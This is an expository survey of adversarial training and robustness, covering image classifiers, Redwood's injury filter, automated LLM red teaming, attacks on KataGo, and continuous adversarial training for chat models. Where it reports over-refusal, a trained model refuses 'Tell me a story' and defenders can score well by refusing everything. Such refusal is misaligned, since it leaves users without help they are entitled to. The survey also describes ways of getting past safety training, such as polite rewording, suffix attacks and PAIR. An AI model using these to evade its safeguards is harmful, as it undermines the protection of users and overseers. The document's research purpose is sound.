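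Kaufmann and colleagues recommend L2 training as the stronger baseline, but the detailed results for these two ResNet-50s support that advice less strongly than the averages do. The L2-trained network's whole advantage comes from the JPEG attack, under which it classified 39.7% of images correctly and the L∞-trained network 6.9%. Over the other seven attacks, the L2-trained network averaged 10.2% and the L∞-trained network 10.4%. The earlier experiment by Kang and colleagues is better evidence for L2 training, because there the L2-trained network also did better against L1 and elastic attacks.

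The L2-trained ResNet-50's weakest result was also far below its 13.9% average: it classified only 0.3% of images correctly under the kaleidoscope attack. Against a hostile party, the weakest result matters more than the average because, as *Position* (2024) points out, an attacker can choose an attack that the defence was not built for. The paper adds that existing defences against multiple or unforeseen attacks cannot guarantee satisfactory performance.

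### Training that carries over better

Surprisingly, the table shows ConvNeXt-V2-large beating both adversarially trained ResNet-50s on the held-out attacks, even though it had no adversarial training and failed on every image under the L∞ attack. ConvNeXt-V2-large is a much bigger network and had extra pretraining, so this result doesn't show that adversarial training is useless. Among the ResNet-50s trained without an adversary, the best result came from CutMix, a way of altering the training images, and it reached only 6.1%. The comparison shows that robustness within the declared perturbation limits is a poor guide to robustness outside them.

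Kaufmann and colleagues also tried to improve on plain adversarial training by combining L∞ training with PixMix, another way of altering training images without an adversary. On CIFAR-10, this raised the average over the held-out attacks from 37.3% to 45.1%, although PixMix alone reached only 15.0%.

Changing the set of allowed perturbations also helped. Perceptual adversarial training limits how different a perturbed image may look to a person, estimating that difference from an image classifier's internal activations. A network trained this way scored 26.2% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, compared with 22.6% for the best network trained on L∞ or L2 perturbations. Adding a penalty on variation in the network's higher-level features raised the score to 29.5%. Volpi and colleagues had earlier used a similar distance to help networks generalise to unseen domains.

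The largest reported gain came from a method that learns which perturbations to train on, to cover several size limits at once. It scored 51.1% on the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark, against 21.4% for the reported best baseline. That baseline seems low, because other adversarially trained networks in the same paper scored over 40% on the same benchmark, so the real advantage may be much smaller.

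### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training usually makes a classifier worse on unaltered images. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey of the field, treats this as the general result. Kaufmann and colleagues measured the cost for ResNet-50 at several sizes of L2 perturbation:

| Size in training | Unaltered images | Eight held-out attacks |
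|---|---|---|
| none | 76.1% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 69.1% | 6.4% |
| 3 | 62.8% | 12.2% |
| 5 | 56.1% | 13.9% |

The returns diminish as size increases. Going from size 1 to size 3 reduces ordinary accuracy by 6.3 percentage points and improves performance against held-out attacks by 5.8 points. Going from 3 to 5 reduces ordinary accuracy by another 6.7 points but improves performance against held-out attacks by only 1.7.

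Whether the method is worth using depends on how often attacks occur and how much harm they do. If every error is equally bad, the network trained at size 5 makes fewer errors than the ordinary one only when the held-out attacks make up more than about 62% of inputs. Even for the L∞ attack, which resembles what the L∞-trained network was trained on, the break-even share is about 36%. If attacks are rare, the method therefore increases total errors, and it makes sense only where the errors it prevents are far worse than the ones it adds, as they may be with rare failures.

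The loss of accuracy on unaltered images can be reduced, though. Adding PixMix to L∞ training on CIFAR-10 raised that accuracy from 89.3% to 91.4% and also improved robustness. Generated data may help as well. With L2 training, networks trained on a version of CIFAR-10 enlarged a thousandfold by a diffusion model reached 95.2% on unaltered images and 51.2% on held-out attacks, compared with 82.3% and 45.8% for training on the original data. But the training on the original data used perturbations twice as large, so the extra data doesn't account for the whole difference.

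### Shifts that nobody designed

The attacks described so far all alter an existing photograph. A deployed classifier must also classify new photographs, taken in other places and by other people. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions to study whether robustness to artificial changes helps with this kind of shift.

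They first had to separate robustness from general skill. A model with higher accuracy on the ordinary test set will usually have higher accuracy on a shifted one as well, without being any more robust. Taori and colleagues therefore took 78 models with no special robustness training and fitted a line that predicts accuracy under the shift from ordinary accuracy. If acc₁ is a model's ordinary accuracy, acc₂ its accuracy under the shift and β the prediction from the line, then:

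effective robustness = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

A model on the line scores zero. A positive score means the model performs better under the shift than expected from its ordinary accuracy.

Effective robustness can make a harmful method look good, because lowering a model's ordinary accuracy also lowers its predicted accuracy under the shift. The researchers therefore added a second measure, relative robustness, which is the model's accuracy under the shift with the treatment minus its accuracy under the shift without it. Suppose a network scores 80% normally and 60% under a shift, and adversarial training changes these to 70% and 54%. If ordinary models with 70% accuracy typically get 47% under the shift, the treated network has an effective robustness of +7 points and a relative robustness of −6 points. It loses less accuracy under the shift than expected, but users facing the shift would still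 be better off with the original network.

Results on video were similar. Taori and colleagues took frames from short clips and scored each model on the frame it classified worst among neighbouring frames that look nearly identical to a human viewer. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video collection and 4.9 on another. For the ResNet-50s, however, average relative robustness was −8.5 and −0.7 points. Adversarial training made predictions steadier from frame to frame, as one might hope from a method that trains on small changes, but the loss of ordinary accuracy outweighed this gain.

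Robustness training mostly gave no benefit on test sets that other researchers had collected separately. One such set, ImageNetV2, reproduces the original ImageNet test set with new photographs. Models do worse on it than on the original, although people do about equally well on both. A model's accuracy on the original predicted its accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly, and robustness training seldom made a model do better or worse than predicted. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2, meaning accuracy beyond that prediction, had practically no correlation with robustness to gradient-based attacks (−0.05) and a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to artificial corruptions such as blur, noise and fog.

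More training data was the main exception. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and several trained on a billion Instagram pictures had 1.5. But the benefit was small and unreliable. Two networks trained on Google's collection of 300 million images scored 1.1 and −0.23 points. In the best case on ImageNetV2, extra data reduced the drop in accuracy from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

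Adversarial training did better on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. One model combined adversarial training with a change to the network that removes noise from its internal features. It had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7 points, so its accuracy on these images also rose in absolute terms. This may be because a painting keeps an object's shape but loses the fine texture of a photograph, and adversarial training discourages a network from relying on that texture. The best model trained with extra data still had a higher effective robustness, at 29.1 points.

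Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-A, another test set in the comparison, by downloading labelled photographs and keeping those that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 did little better than chance on it. Among more accurate models, each additional percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A, so the gap between the two accuracies closed much faster than it did for the test sets collected without such a filter. A test set made of one model's failures can thus look extremely hard but remain a challenge for less time than an ordinary new sample of photographs.

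### When adversarial examples improve a classifier

The results in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) seem at first to contradict much of this. Their method, AdvProp, raised the accuracy of a large network, EfficientNet-B7, by 0.7 points on the ordinary images of ImageNet. Accuracy also rose on three shifted test sets, by 7.0 points on ImageNet-A, by 6.5 on ImageNet-C, which applies corruptions such as noise and fog, and by 4.8 on Stylized-ImageNet, which repaints the images in other styles.

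Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale activations using their average and spread over a batch of images. Adversarial images produce different averages and spreads from clean ones, so in AdvProp, Xie and colleagues gave the network two sets of these layers, one for clean images and one for adversarial images.

1. Take a batch of clean images and search for adversarial versions of them, using the additional normalisation layers.
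2. Pass the clean images through the original layers and the adversarial images through the additional ones.
3. Update the network on both. All its other weights are common to the two kinds of image.
4. After training, discard the additional layers and use the network with the original ones.

The adversarial images serve as extra training data that prevents overfitting, while the clean images keep their own statistics. Xie and colleagues aimed mainly to improve recognition rather than resistance to attacks. Larger networks benefited more. The method requires considerably more computation during training, which *Fast AdvProp* (2022) tries to reduce.

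In the comparison by Taori and colleagues, AdvProp had the highest accuracy on ImageNet-R of any model without extra data, 57.8%, and an effective robustness of 7.5 points. Training on adversarial examples can therefore help with some natural shifts, if it does not reduce ordinary accuracy too much. Whether it helps also depends on the size of the perturbations, as the ResNet-50 results showed.

The kind of test explains part of the remaining disagreement. ImageNet-C measures average performance, because its corruptions are random and not tuned against the model, so a network can do well on typical snow and still fail when an adversary chooses where the flakes go. Kaufmann and colleagues found that performance on ImageNet-C correlates with performance on their own attacks before those attacks are optimized. After optimization, the pattern of results looks more like that for L∞ and L2 attacks.

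*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compares classifiers on CIFAR-10. One that Kireev and colleagues had trained to withstand corruptions got 94.75% of ordinary images right and averaged 80.39% under shifts that included corruptions and new test sets, but got only 0.16% under an L∞ attack. The most robust adversarially trained classifier in the comparison scored 93.25%, 76.04% and 70.76% on the same three tests. Someone worried about worst cases would therefore have chosen the wrong classifier by testing on random corruptions.

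Training on individual corruptions also does not reliably improve robustness. Taori and colleagues found that accuracy under brightness changes or Gaussian blur predicted accuracy on new test sets better than most other artificial measures. But models trained on those corruptions had no substantial effective robustness on the new test sets.

### Robustness itself under a shift

A deployed classifier may face attacks on photographs that already differ from its training data. Li and colleagues measured how much robustness remains in this case by testing 706 adversarially trained models in two ways. The first test used the same kind of attack as in training, but on images that came from other collections or had one of 15 corruptions added. The second kept the original images but used six attacks that the models had not been trained against, including larger perturbations, recolouring and warping.

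The table shows the average fall in accuracy under attack, in percentage points:

| Training | Changed images, same attack | Same images, unforeseen attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 18 | 18 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 20 | 42 |
| ImageNet, L∞ | 27 | 22 |

Some shifts caused much larger drops than others. For the L∞ models on CIFAR-10, the drop was 30 points under fog, 32 under lower contrast, and 38 on a collection of artistic renditions.

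The most robust models lost the most percentage points. The top L∞ model on CIFAR-10 fell from 70.76% to an average of 40.14% over both kinds of test, while the lowest-ranked model in the published selection fell from 43.33% to 25.08%. Li and colleagues interpret this as diminishing returns. But the two models kept about the same share of their robustness (57% and 58%), so progress on the original test still partly carried over.

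How much robustness carries over depends on the shift. Among the CIFAR-10 models with L∞ training, those that were ten points more robust to the attack used in training tended to be about 6.6 points more robust to larger L∞ attacks or L2 attacks. For attacks outside this family, such as recolouring and warping, the difference was only about 3.7 points, and the correlation was much weaker.

Li and colleagues extended such trend lines to estimate how robust current methods could become on shifted images. On CIFAR-10, the line for natural shifts has a slope of 0.64 and an intercept of −6.3, so even a model with perfect robustness on the original images would be only about 58% robust on the shifted ones. For ImageNet, they predict a ceiling of 43% on shifted images. These estimates extrapolate well beyond any model they tested, and a new kind of training might not follow the line.

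Some existing models do not keep their robustness ranking under distribution shift. One method ranked 22nd for robustness on the original CIFAR-10 images, but its robustness fell by 46 points under Gaussian noise, compared with an average of 9, and it dropped to 57th overall. Another, by Pang and colleagues, rose from 70th to third. Its accuracy was a modest 53.84% under the attack used in training, but 46.20% under unforeseen attacks, compared with 35.80% for the top-ranked model. A developer choosing between Pang's model and the top-ranked one by their accuracy under the training attack would have picked the one more vulnerable to unforeseen attacks.

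## Searching for failures and repairing them in rounds

Gradient-based searches such as projected gradient descent work well on images, because pixels can change by tiny amounts without affecting the correct label. They are harder to apply to stories and board games. Words can't change by tiny amounts, and a single new word can make a harmless sentence violent, so someone has to judge every altered text again.

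The adversary is therefore often a person or another model. People can write anything and recognise failures that no rule describes, but they are slow. A model can produce many attempts quickly, but it needs an automatic score to learn from and tends to repeat whatever scored well. Gradients still help with text by indicating which words matter most.

### The injury filter

Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried all of these in one project. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) describe a system meant to continue short stories without injuring any characters. A language model reads three sentences of fan fiction and proposes a fourth. A second model, the classifier, scores how likely the new sentence is to introduce an injury, and the system discards the sentence if its score is above a threshold. A failure is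 a sentence that introduces an injury but gets past the classifier. An injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and illness and death also counted.

The researchers chose a simple task so that contractors could recognise failures. They assumed that people can reliably check tens of thousands of outputs during training, but not the hundreds of millions that a deployed system might produce.

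The baseline classifier learned from 166,210 labelled snippets, each made up of a prompt and a continuation. About 10% of the snippets were injurious. Three rounds of attack followed.

1. **Handwritten examples.** Contractors typed prompts and continuations into a web page that showed the classifier's score. They could submit a snippet if they thought it injurious and the score was below 5%. This gave 1,492 training snippets.
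2. **Paraphrases.** GPT-3, a language model, reworded the handwritten examples, and the researchers kept the versions that the classifier passed as safe. This gave 12,514 snippets.
3. **Tool-assisted rewrites.** Contractors edited snippets with a tool that used gradients to highlight the words with the most influence on the score. Clicking on a word brought up plausible replacements, ranked by how far each would lower the score. This gave 4,904 snippets.

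People then labelled all of these snippets and judged only 46% of the handwritten ones, 21% of the paraphrases and 62% of the rewrites to be injurious. The classifier was therefore right to pass most of the paraphrases. If the researchers had assumed that every paraphrase kept the injury of the original, they would have trained the classifier on thousands of wrong labels.

After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on everything collected so far. They also removed as many original snippets as they had added, keeping the total at 166,210, so any improvement came from the kind of examples rather than their number.

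The filter's threshold mattered as much as its training. The researchers had contractors compare filtered continuations with unfiltered ones, then chose the strictest threshold that hardly reduced quality. The filter rejected any sentence with an estimated chance of injury above about 0.2%. It also rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, but this did little harm because the generator could propose another. Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of the system's reliability to this strict threshold, and they do not know whether other tasks would allow one. If a task had only one right answer, a system could not discard a quarter of its good outputs.

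### What the tests could and couldn't show

The researchers measured robustness by how long contractors needed to find a failure. The average rose from 20 minutes for the baseline classifier to 44 minutes for the final one without the tool, and from 13 minutes to 26 with it. The 44-minute average has a wide 95% confidence interval of 31 to 67 minutes, but both comparisons suggest that the training roughly doubled the time attackers needed.

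The ordinary test used 100,033 fresh snippets, of which 2,447 were injurious. The baseline and final classifiers each missed two of the injurious snippets, and the classifier trained after the first round missed three. Adversarial training evidently didn't damage ordinary performance, but the counts are too small to show whether it helped. Two misses in 2,447 are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%. Even if the training had halved the rate, demonstrating this with reasonable confidence would take roughly two million labelled snippets.

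Some failures remained, though they were mostly milder. One researcher rated ten failures from each classifier without knowing which classifier had produced them. The worst in the baseline sample was a remark that a character had only one hand left. The worst in the final classifier's sample was a scene in the afterlife in which a woman sees her father, which implies that he has died too.

Borderline cases like this are also the hardest to label. Pairs of labellers disagreed on about 0.4% of the ordinary test snippets and on 10.2% of the adversarial ones. Improving the model pushes the adversary towards borderline cases, where the failure detector is least reliable.

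Ziegler and colleagues also checked whether the repairs had created new weaknesses. Attacks written against the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so most of these failures had been there from the start and remained after all three rounds.

### Redwood's second thoughts

In September 2022 Redwood Research published a much less favourable assessment, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. The system fell well short of the project's aim, which was that, as far as anyone could tell, it would never produce an injury. It still failed on randomly drawn prompts, and adversarial training had not reduced the rate of these failures. Redwood regretted the positive tone of its first announcement.

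The milder failures found by contractors had also been misleading. After the paper came out, a team member used the rewriting tool to construct, in about 40 minutes, a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious, below the strict threshold.

Redwood suggests several reasons for the disappointing result. Contractors were told to get the score as low as possible, which led them to write about ambiguous injuries, so the classifier never trained on blatant ones. Many contractors also found a simple trick and kept using it. The researchers updated the target model only once during the tool-assisted round, so contractors had no need to find new tricks. Frequent small updates might have stopped each trick from working soon after contractors found it.

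The classifier had barely learned from the adversarial examples either. At a threshold of 50% instead of 0.2%, it classified more than 99% of the tool-assisted rewrites in the validation set as safe, although labellers had judged most of them injurious. Redwood attributes this to the model's small size.

Redwood also suspects that the doubling of the search time may overstate how much the classifier improved. Attacked text may have telltale signs, such as odd words chosen to lower the score. A classifier can learn to flag these signs and so look more robust against the same tool, without getting any better at recognising injuries in ordinary prose. More rounds should help, because text with recognisable signs would stop getting through, and contractors would have to write failures that look like normal stories.

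Poor choices could explain the project's outcome, so Redwood does not treat it as proof that the method fails. Redwood also came to see the task as a bad model of the catastrophes it cares about. The classifier could fail because it misunderstood a sentence, and a larger model would make fewer such mistakes without revealing much about alignment. Redwood would rather study failures that require skill, which a capable model can avoid by not carrying them out.

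### Letting a model do the attacking

The Redwood team had also tried to train a language model as the adversary, without success. Scoring the attacker's text was difficult, because a model that could identify injurious sentences more accurately than the classifier could have been used to build a better classifier. The researchers instead trained two classifiers on somewhat different data and rewarded the attacker for text on which the two disagreed. The classifiers often disagreed because one had wrongly rejected a harmless sentence, and the attacker's output also became repetitive.

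Later researchers automated the whole loop for chat models, where a separate model can classify answers as harmful or harmless. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) describes a typical procedure. ("Red teaming" means looking for a system's weaknesses by playing the attacker.) The attacking model writes 16 prompts for each of 96 harmful requests. The defending model answers, a classifier marks whether each attack succeeded, and the attacker trains on the results. After a second such pass, the defender trains on pairs of answers that rank a short refusal above the harmful answer the defender gave.

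Without harmless requests in the training data, the defender could do well by refusing everything. The procedure therefore includes harmless requests on which the original helpful answer ranks above a refusal. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) deals with the same problem by mixing harmless requests into every batch and rewarding the defender for answering them helpfully.

*CHASE* (2026) reports three rounds of a similar contest. The researchers tested each defender on five held-out attacks and scored the harmfulness of its answers on a scale called StrongREJECT. The average score fell from about 0.48 for the original model to 0.272 after the first round, 0.162 after the second and 0.115 after the third. These are successive reductions of 43%, 40% and 29%. The researchers interpret the shrinking gains as convergence, but three rounds are too few to show whether the score would settle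 near zero or well above it.

Whether the defender appears to improve also depends on the failure detector. Over these rounds, the attacker's raw success rate rose from 51% to 62% and then 76%, but its StrongREJECT score fell from 0.47 to 0.24 and then 0.22, because the answers it obtained had become much less useful for the original harmful purpose.

Automated attackers can produce a narrower range of attacks as they learn. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), the share of attacks that presented the request as hypothetical rose from 16% in the first round to 56% in the sixth. By rounds 8 to 12, the defender favoured the refusal more strongly than the original model did on every training pair checked, but this result means less when the pairs have become similar. The defender's updates were also short, so the experiment does not show what longer training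 would do.

One remedy is to reward an adversary for variety as well as success. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method for testing agents that play with or against others. MADRID collects a varied set of situations in which the agents fail, and it needs neither gradients nor a trained adversary.

### Superhuman Go programs

Go lacks several of the difficulties Redwood faced. The rules determine who has won, each player has a limited number of legal moves, and the best programs play far better than any person. If repeated search and repair can make any system robust, Go should be a favourable place to try it.

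KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, learns by playing against itself. Before each move it explores possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it explores. At 64 visits per move it already plays at a superhuman level. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary by having it repeatedly play a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query the copy's network to predict its replies, but had no access to the weights or gradients. It won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

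The strategy that beats KataGo is so weak in general that amateurs can defeat it. It gets KataGo to form a ring around a small group of the adversary's stones. KataGo wrongly evaluates the ring as safe and doesn't defend it while the adversary surrounds and captures it. A human player would capture the small group first.

In December 2022 KataGo's developer set 0.08% of its training games to start from positions containing such rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The updated program learned to beat the original adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained that adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the updated program. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked newer versions in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The table gives the results at 4,096 visits, with the adversary's total training computation as a share of the program's.

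| KataGo version | Adversarial training so far | New adversary's win rate | Adversary's share of computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | none | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | 5 months | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 65% | 13% |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 75% | 9% |
| Tseng and colleagues' own version | nine rounds | 59% | 26% |

Each repair worked against the attack it was aimed at. In February 2024 the developer added positions from two of the new adversaries to KataGo's training. One adversary's win rate fell from 65% to 3%. The other, which used an unrelated trick to make KataGo give away two stones for no reason, fell from 91% to 0% over 200 games. The researchers then trained a new adversary against the repaired program, and it won 75% of games with a larger, more oblong ring. It still won 56% when KataGo used 65,536 visits per move.

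KataGo's developer had devoted only a small part of training to these positions, so Tseng and colleagues tried more intensive adversarial training. For nine rounds, they alternated between training an adversary and training the program, which played 18% of its games against the latest adversary. At 256 visits, the program quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against each adversary and kept its defences against all earlier ones. The ninth adversary still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

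The researchers also started a new adversary from an early checkpoint that had not yet discovered the ring. Without ever playing the eight intermediate versions, it found another ring attack and won 81% of games at 512 visits, using 5% of the program's computation. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the nine rounds had provided some protection. They had also reduced the program's ordinary skill somewhat, since the original KataGo won 66% of its games against the hardened version.

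Tseng and colleagues had to define success carefully, even in a game with clear rules. One adversary learned to drag games out until they reached the move limit, when the software declared a winner from the unfinished board. The researchers had to start scoring these games as losses for the adversary.

They then tested whether the weakness came from KataGo's type of network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches. They trained a Go program from scratch using a different design, a vision transformer, and an adversary beat it in 78% of games with the same kind of attack. They suspect the cause is self-play training, in which a program only plays opponents that share its blind spots.

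More recent work on Go does not report a fix. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still lists KataGo's exploitability among the imperfections of programs trained this way, though it cites earlier attacks and did not test for new ones. The paper uses exhaustive search to prove the outcome of particular positions. Such a proof rules out missed failures, but only for that position.

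### Does the supply of failures run out?

Paul Christiano, who proposed the injury-filter project, gave a general reason for pessimism in 2018. In his example, finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds, so the tenth takes 17 minutes, the twentieth 12 days and the thirtieth 34 years. He concludes that, because the world is far more complex than any training procedure, deployment will reveal many types of failure that the search could never find.

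Under this assumption, doubling the search time reveals only one more type of failure. If deployment covers a million times as much as the developers' search did, it will reveal about 20 more types. A longer search doesn't reduce that number if deployment is still a million times larger.

The argument underestimates the adversary because it treats a second of search as equal to a second of deployment. In the Redwood study, about 3 in 100,000 outputs of the filtered baseline system were injurious. Someone reading random outputs at ten seconds each would need more than 90 hours to find one, whereas contractors with the tool needed 13 minutes. This comparison overstates the tool's advantage, because the contractors mostly found borderline cases, but directed search can clearly make up for a good deal of the difference in scale between search and deployment.

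A more serious objection is that failures may share causes. If a million failing inputs come from fifty faults, and each repair removes one fault completely, fifty successful searches are enough. This happened in CoinRun, where training on a few levels with the coin in new places stopped the agent from ignoring the coin in other levels too. The Redwood results give some support, since training on handwritten examples and paraphrases also made the tool-assisted attack harder.

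Shared causes reduce the number of searches, but each search may still take twice as long as the one before. Suppose the most common fault affects one input in 1,000 and each further fault affects half as many inputs as the one before. A random search finds the common faults first and needs about twice as long to find each new one. After 20 repairs, the remaining faults together affect about two inputs in a billion. That would be excellent for many purposes, but a service with a billion queries a day would still fail about twice a day, and a hostile user or a shift in the inputs could make those failures much more frequent.

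The Go results suggest that a repair can fix only part of a fault, whereas this calculation assumes that each repair removes all of it. A human player sees all the ring attacks as versions of one mistake, and the same simple defence works against all of them. The programs learned to handle the rings they had encountered, but then lost to rings with a different size, position or interior. A repair therefore extends only to cases that the model processes in a similar way, which may be a much narrower group than a person would expect.

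The trend in how much computation the search needs is also hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues found that each gain in win rate took more computation against a repaired KataGo than against the original. But the adversary that beat the May 2024 version needed only 293 GPU-days of additional training (one GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day), while the one that beat the December 2023 version had needed 1,098. Tseng and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to a slow training schedule and bad luck in the earlier run. If the computation needed stays flat, the search has not come close to exhausting the failures, but a rise may mean either that few failures remain or only that this particular adversary can't find the rest.

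Christiano is hopeful partly because he aims to rule out only malign failures, in which the system competently pursues the wrong goal. He considers these less likely than benign failures and easier to avoid. He does not think it necessary, or even possible, to eliminate every benign failure.

### Making the adversary's task easier

Christiano also lists ways to strengthen the search. Several of them give the adversary more information or more freedom:

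- Interpretability tools, which show something of a model's internal workings, could point the adversary to likely failures.
- The same tools could widen the definition of failure. The adversary would succeed if it got the model to reason in a way that would lead to catastrophe in some other situation, even if the output at hand was harmless.
- Verification, meaning a mathematical proof that a model behaves acceptably on a whole set of inputs, could guide the search and enlarge the set of attacks it covers.
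- The adversary could control part of the model's internal computation. Developers would have to limit this power, because an adversary with full control could make any model fail.
- Developers could simplify the inputs that the system receives, so that the adversary can imitate them more easily.
- The adversary could use what Christiano calls amplification, in which an overseer draws on the help of AI systems to become more capable than the model under test.

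*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* proposes that the adversary could describe a situation instead of supplying a complete input. Some dangerous situations are impossible to construct in training because nobody can predict them in full detail. The proposal requires that such descriptions are easy to find when a problem exists, and that a good model can still avoid failing on all of them.

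The Go experiments show why it would help to find attacks with less computation. In the nine-round contest, searching for attacks used 18 times as much computation as the repairs. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation by comparison, so they think a large enough collection of attacks might produce a robust program. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or updating the program while an attacker is still learning to beat it.

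Better tools for seeing failures also carry a risk. Christiano warns that if developers repeatedly train away the failures they can understand, the remaining failures may be ones they can't understand.

### When to stop

Developers can stop searching when the money runs out, when the adversary no longer finds failures, or when each new failure costs too much to find, but failures may remain in every case.

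In the nine-round Go contest, each adversary trained until it won most of its games or reached a limit on computation. Three of the adversaries did rather badly, so the versions of KataGo they attacked looked comparatively robust. But the ninth adversary later beat all of those versions, even at high visit counts. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the three earlier adversaries had got stuck during training. If the researchers had stopped at one of those rounds, they would have overestimated how robust KataGo was.

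The adversary that beat the May 2024 version was still improving when the researchers stopped training it to save computation, so its win rates are a lower limit on how often that version can be beaten.

A more demanding test is to train a new adversary from a different starting point after the last repair, as Tseng and colleagues did. Redwood similarly learned more from one team member with a new approach than from contractors repeating familiar tricks. The defence has failed if the new search succeeds. If it finds nothing, the developers still need a statistical argument to put an upper limit on the failure rate, and that limit would apply only to the kind of input they had sampled.

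Hostile users can keep searching for failures after the developers have stopped. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on AI agents, points out that an attacker always moves last, because they can rerun the developers' search against whatever defence has been deployed.

If developers aren't confident in their methods and their tools reveal even one potential catastrophe, Christiano thinks they should treat it as a near miss and seriously rework the project, instead of training that failure away and carrying on.

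## Language models: covering more of the input distribution

A chat model can receive any text that anyone types, but the automated contests described above train it only on prompts that an attacking model writes. Searching through text also takes a lot of compute. Researchers have greatly reduced that amount since 2024, but they still face the harder problem of prompts that no search comes close to finding.

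### What replaces the box around an image

Text has no equivalent of the small box of harmless pixel changes around an image. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Researchers often define the perturbation set as all the suffixes of a fixed number of tokens that the adversary can add to a prompt. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible 20-token suffixes.

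Adversarial training also has a different aim for language models. An image classifier should give the same label when the picture changes slightly. As Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues explain in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026), safety training for a language model instead requires that the model never produce harmful content, whatever the prompt. The adversary therefore tries to make a particular harmful answer more likely and doesn't need to preserve the prompt's meaning.

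This avoids the labelling problem Redwood had with its paraphrases, because a harmful answer is wrong whichever prompt led to it. But a heavily altered prompt may no longer ask for anything harmful, and the training still rewards the model for refusing it, so developers have to protect the model's usefulness separately.

### Searching among embeddings

A language model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, before processing it. Unlike tokens, embeddings can be changed by tiny amounts. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) uses this to apply the gradient search that works for images to language models, in a method called continuous adversarial training.

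1. Take a harmful request x, a harmful answer ŷ and a refusal y.
2. Shift the embedding of each token in x by a small amount δ, in the direction that makes ŷ more likely. Repeat this ten times, keeping each shift within a limit ε.
3. Update the model so that, on the shifted request, the refusal becomes more likely and the harmful answer less likely.
4. Train on ordinary conversations as well, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything.

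The loss has one term for each of these aims:

loss = −log p(y | x + δ) + log p(ŷ | x + δ) − log p(ordinary answer | ordinary prompt)

In the experiments, ε was 5% to 10% of the average size of an embedding. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) notes that projected gradient descent usually works for this search, as it does for images.

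The continuous search needs 20 passes through the model to compute one attack, whereas an earlier method that searched for suffixes token by token needed 2,570. Xhonneux and colleagues estimate that their whole training takes about 1/299 of the compute used by the earlier method.

They then tested whether robustness to shifted embeddings carries over to attacks made of real text. Robustness improved on average for all five models, which had between 2 and 7 billion parameters. One attack, PAIR, uses a second language model to rewrite a request repeatedly. It succeeded on 40% of requests against a model trained on suffixes and on 10% against the same kind of model trained on embeddings, though it still succeeded often against two of the other models. When the researchers fine-tuned one model in the same way but without the embedding shifts, it became no more robust, so the gain came from the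 search.

These tests were small. One version of the training, which directly compares the refusal with the harmful answer, produced a model that resisted every attack. But the test had only 40 requests, and zero successes in 40 is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 7%. The researchers also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under the continuous attack and its loss under a suffix attack, but their p-value corresponds to only four data points.

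Talking to the trained models revealed a simpler weakness. Most harmful requests in the training data were commands, such as "Tell me" or "Give instructions". The models tended to refuse requests in this style but grant the same requests when phrased with "Could you please". The suffix-trained model even refused "Tell me a story", but it answered a polite request for dangerous instructions.

The adversary searched only near each command, and a polite question lies outside that region. Rewording a request changes many tokens at once and often the length of the prompt, while the continuous search keeps the tokens in order and shifts each token's embedding slightly. *MixAT* (2025) adds that shifted embeddings generally match no real tokens, so some of the training uses inputs that no user could type. It therefore combines the continuous search with attacks written in actual text.

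### Why robustness may need more data

Training on more varied prompts is an obvious remedy, and there is a theoretical reason to expect robustness to need more data than ordinary accuracy does. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, prove this for a simple two-class classification problem. Each input is a list of d numbers, made by adding random noise to every number in the class average, which is a vector θ for one class and −θ for the other.

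The numbers in θ are typically about 1 in size, while the noise grows in proportion to d^(1/4). If d is large, each number in an example is only weak evidence of the class, and a classifier has to add up the evidence from all of them. One training example is still enough for an error rate of at most 1%. The classifier uses the example itself as its weights, and although these weights are mostly noise, the noise largely cancels out over many numbers.

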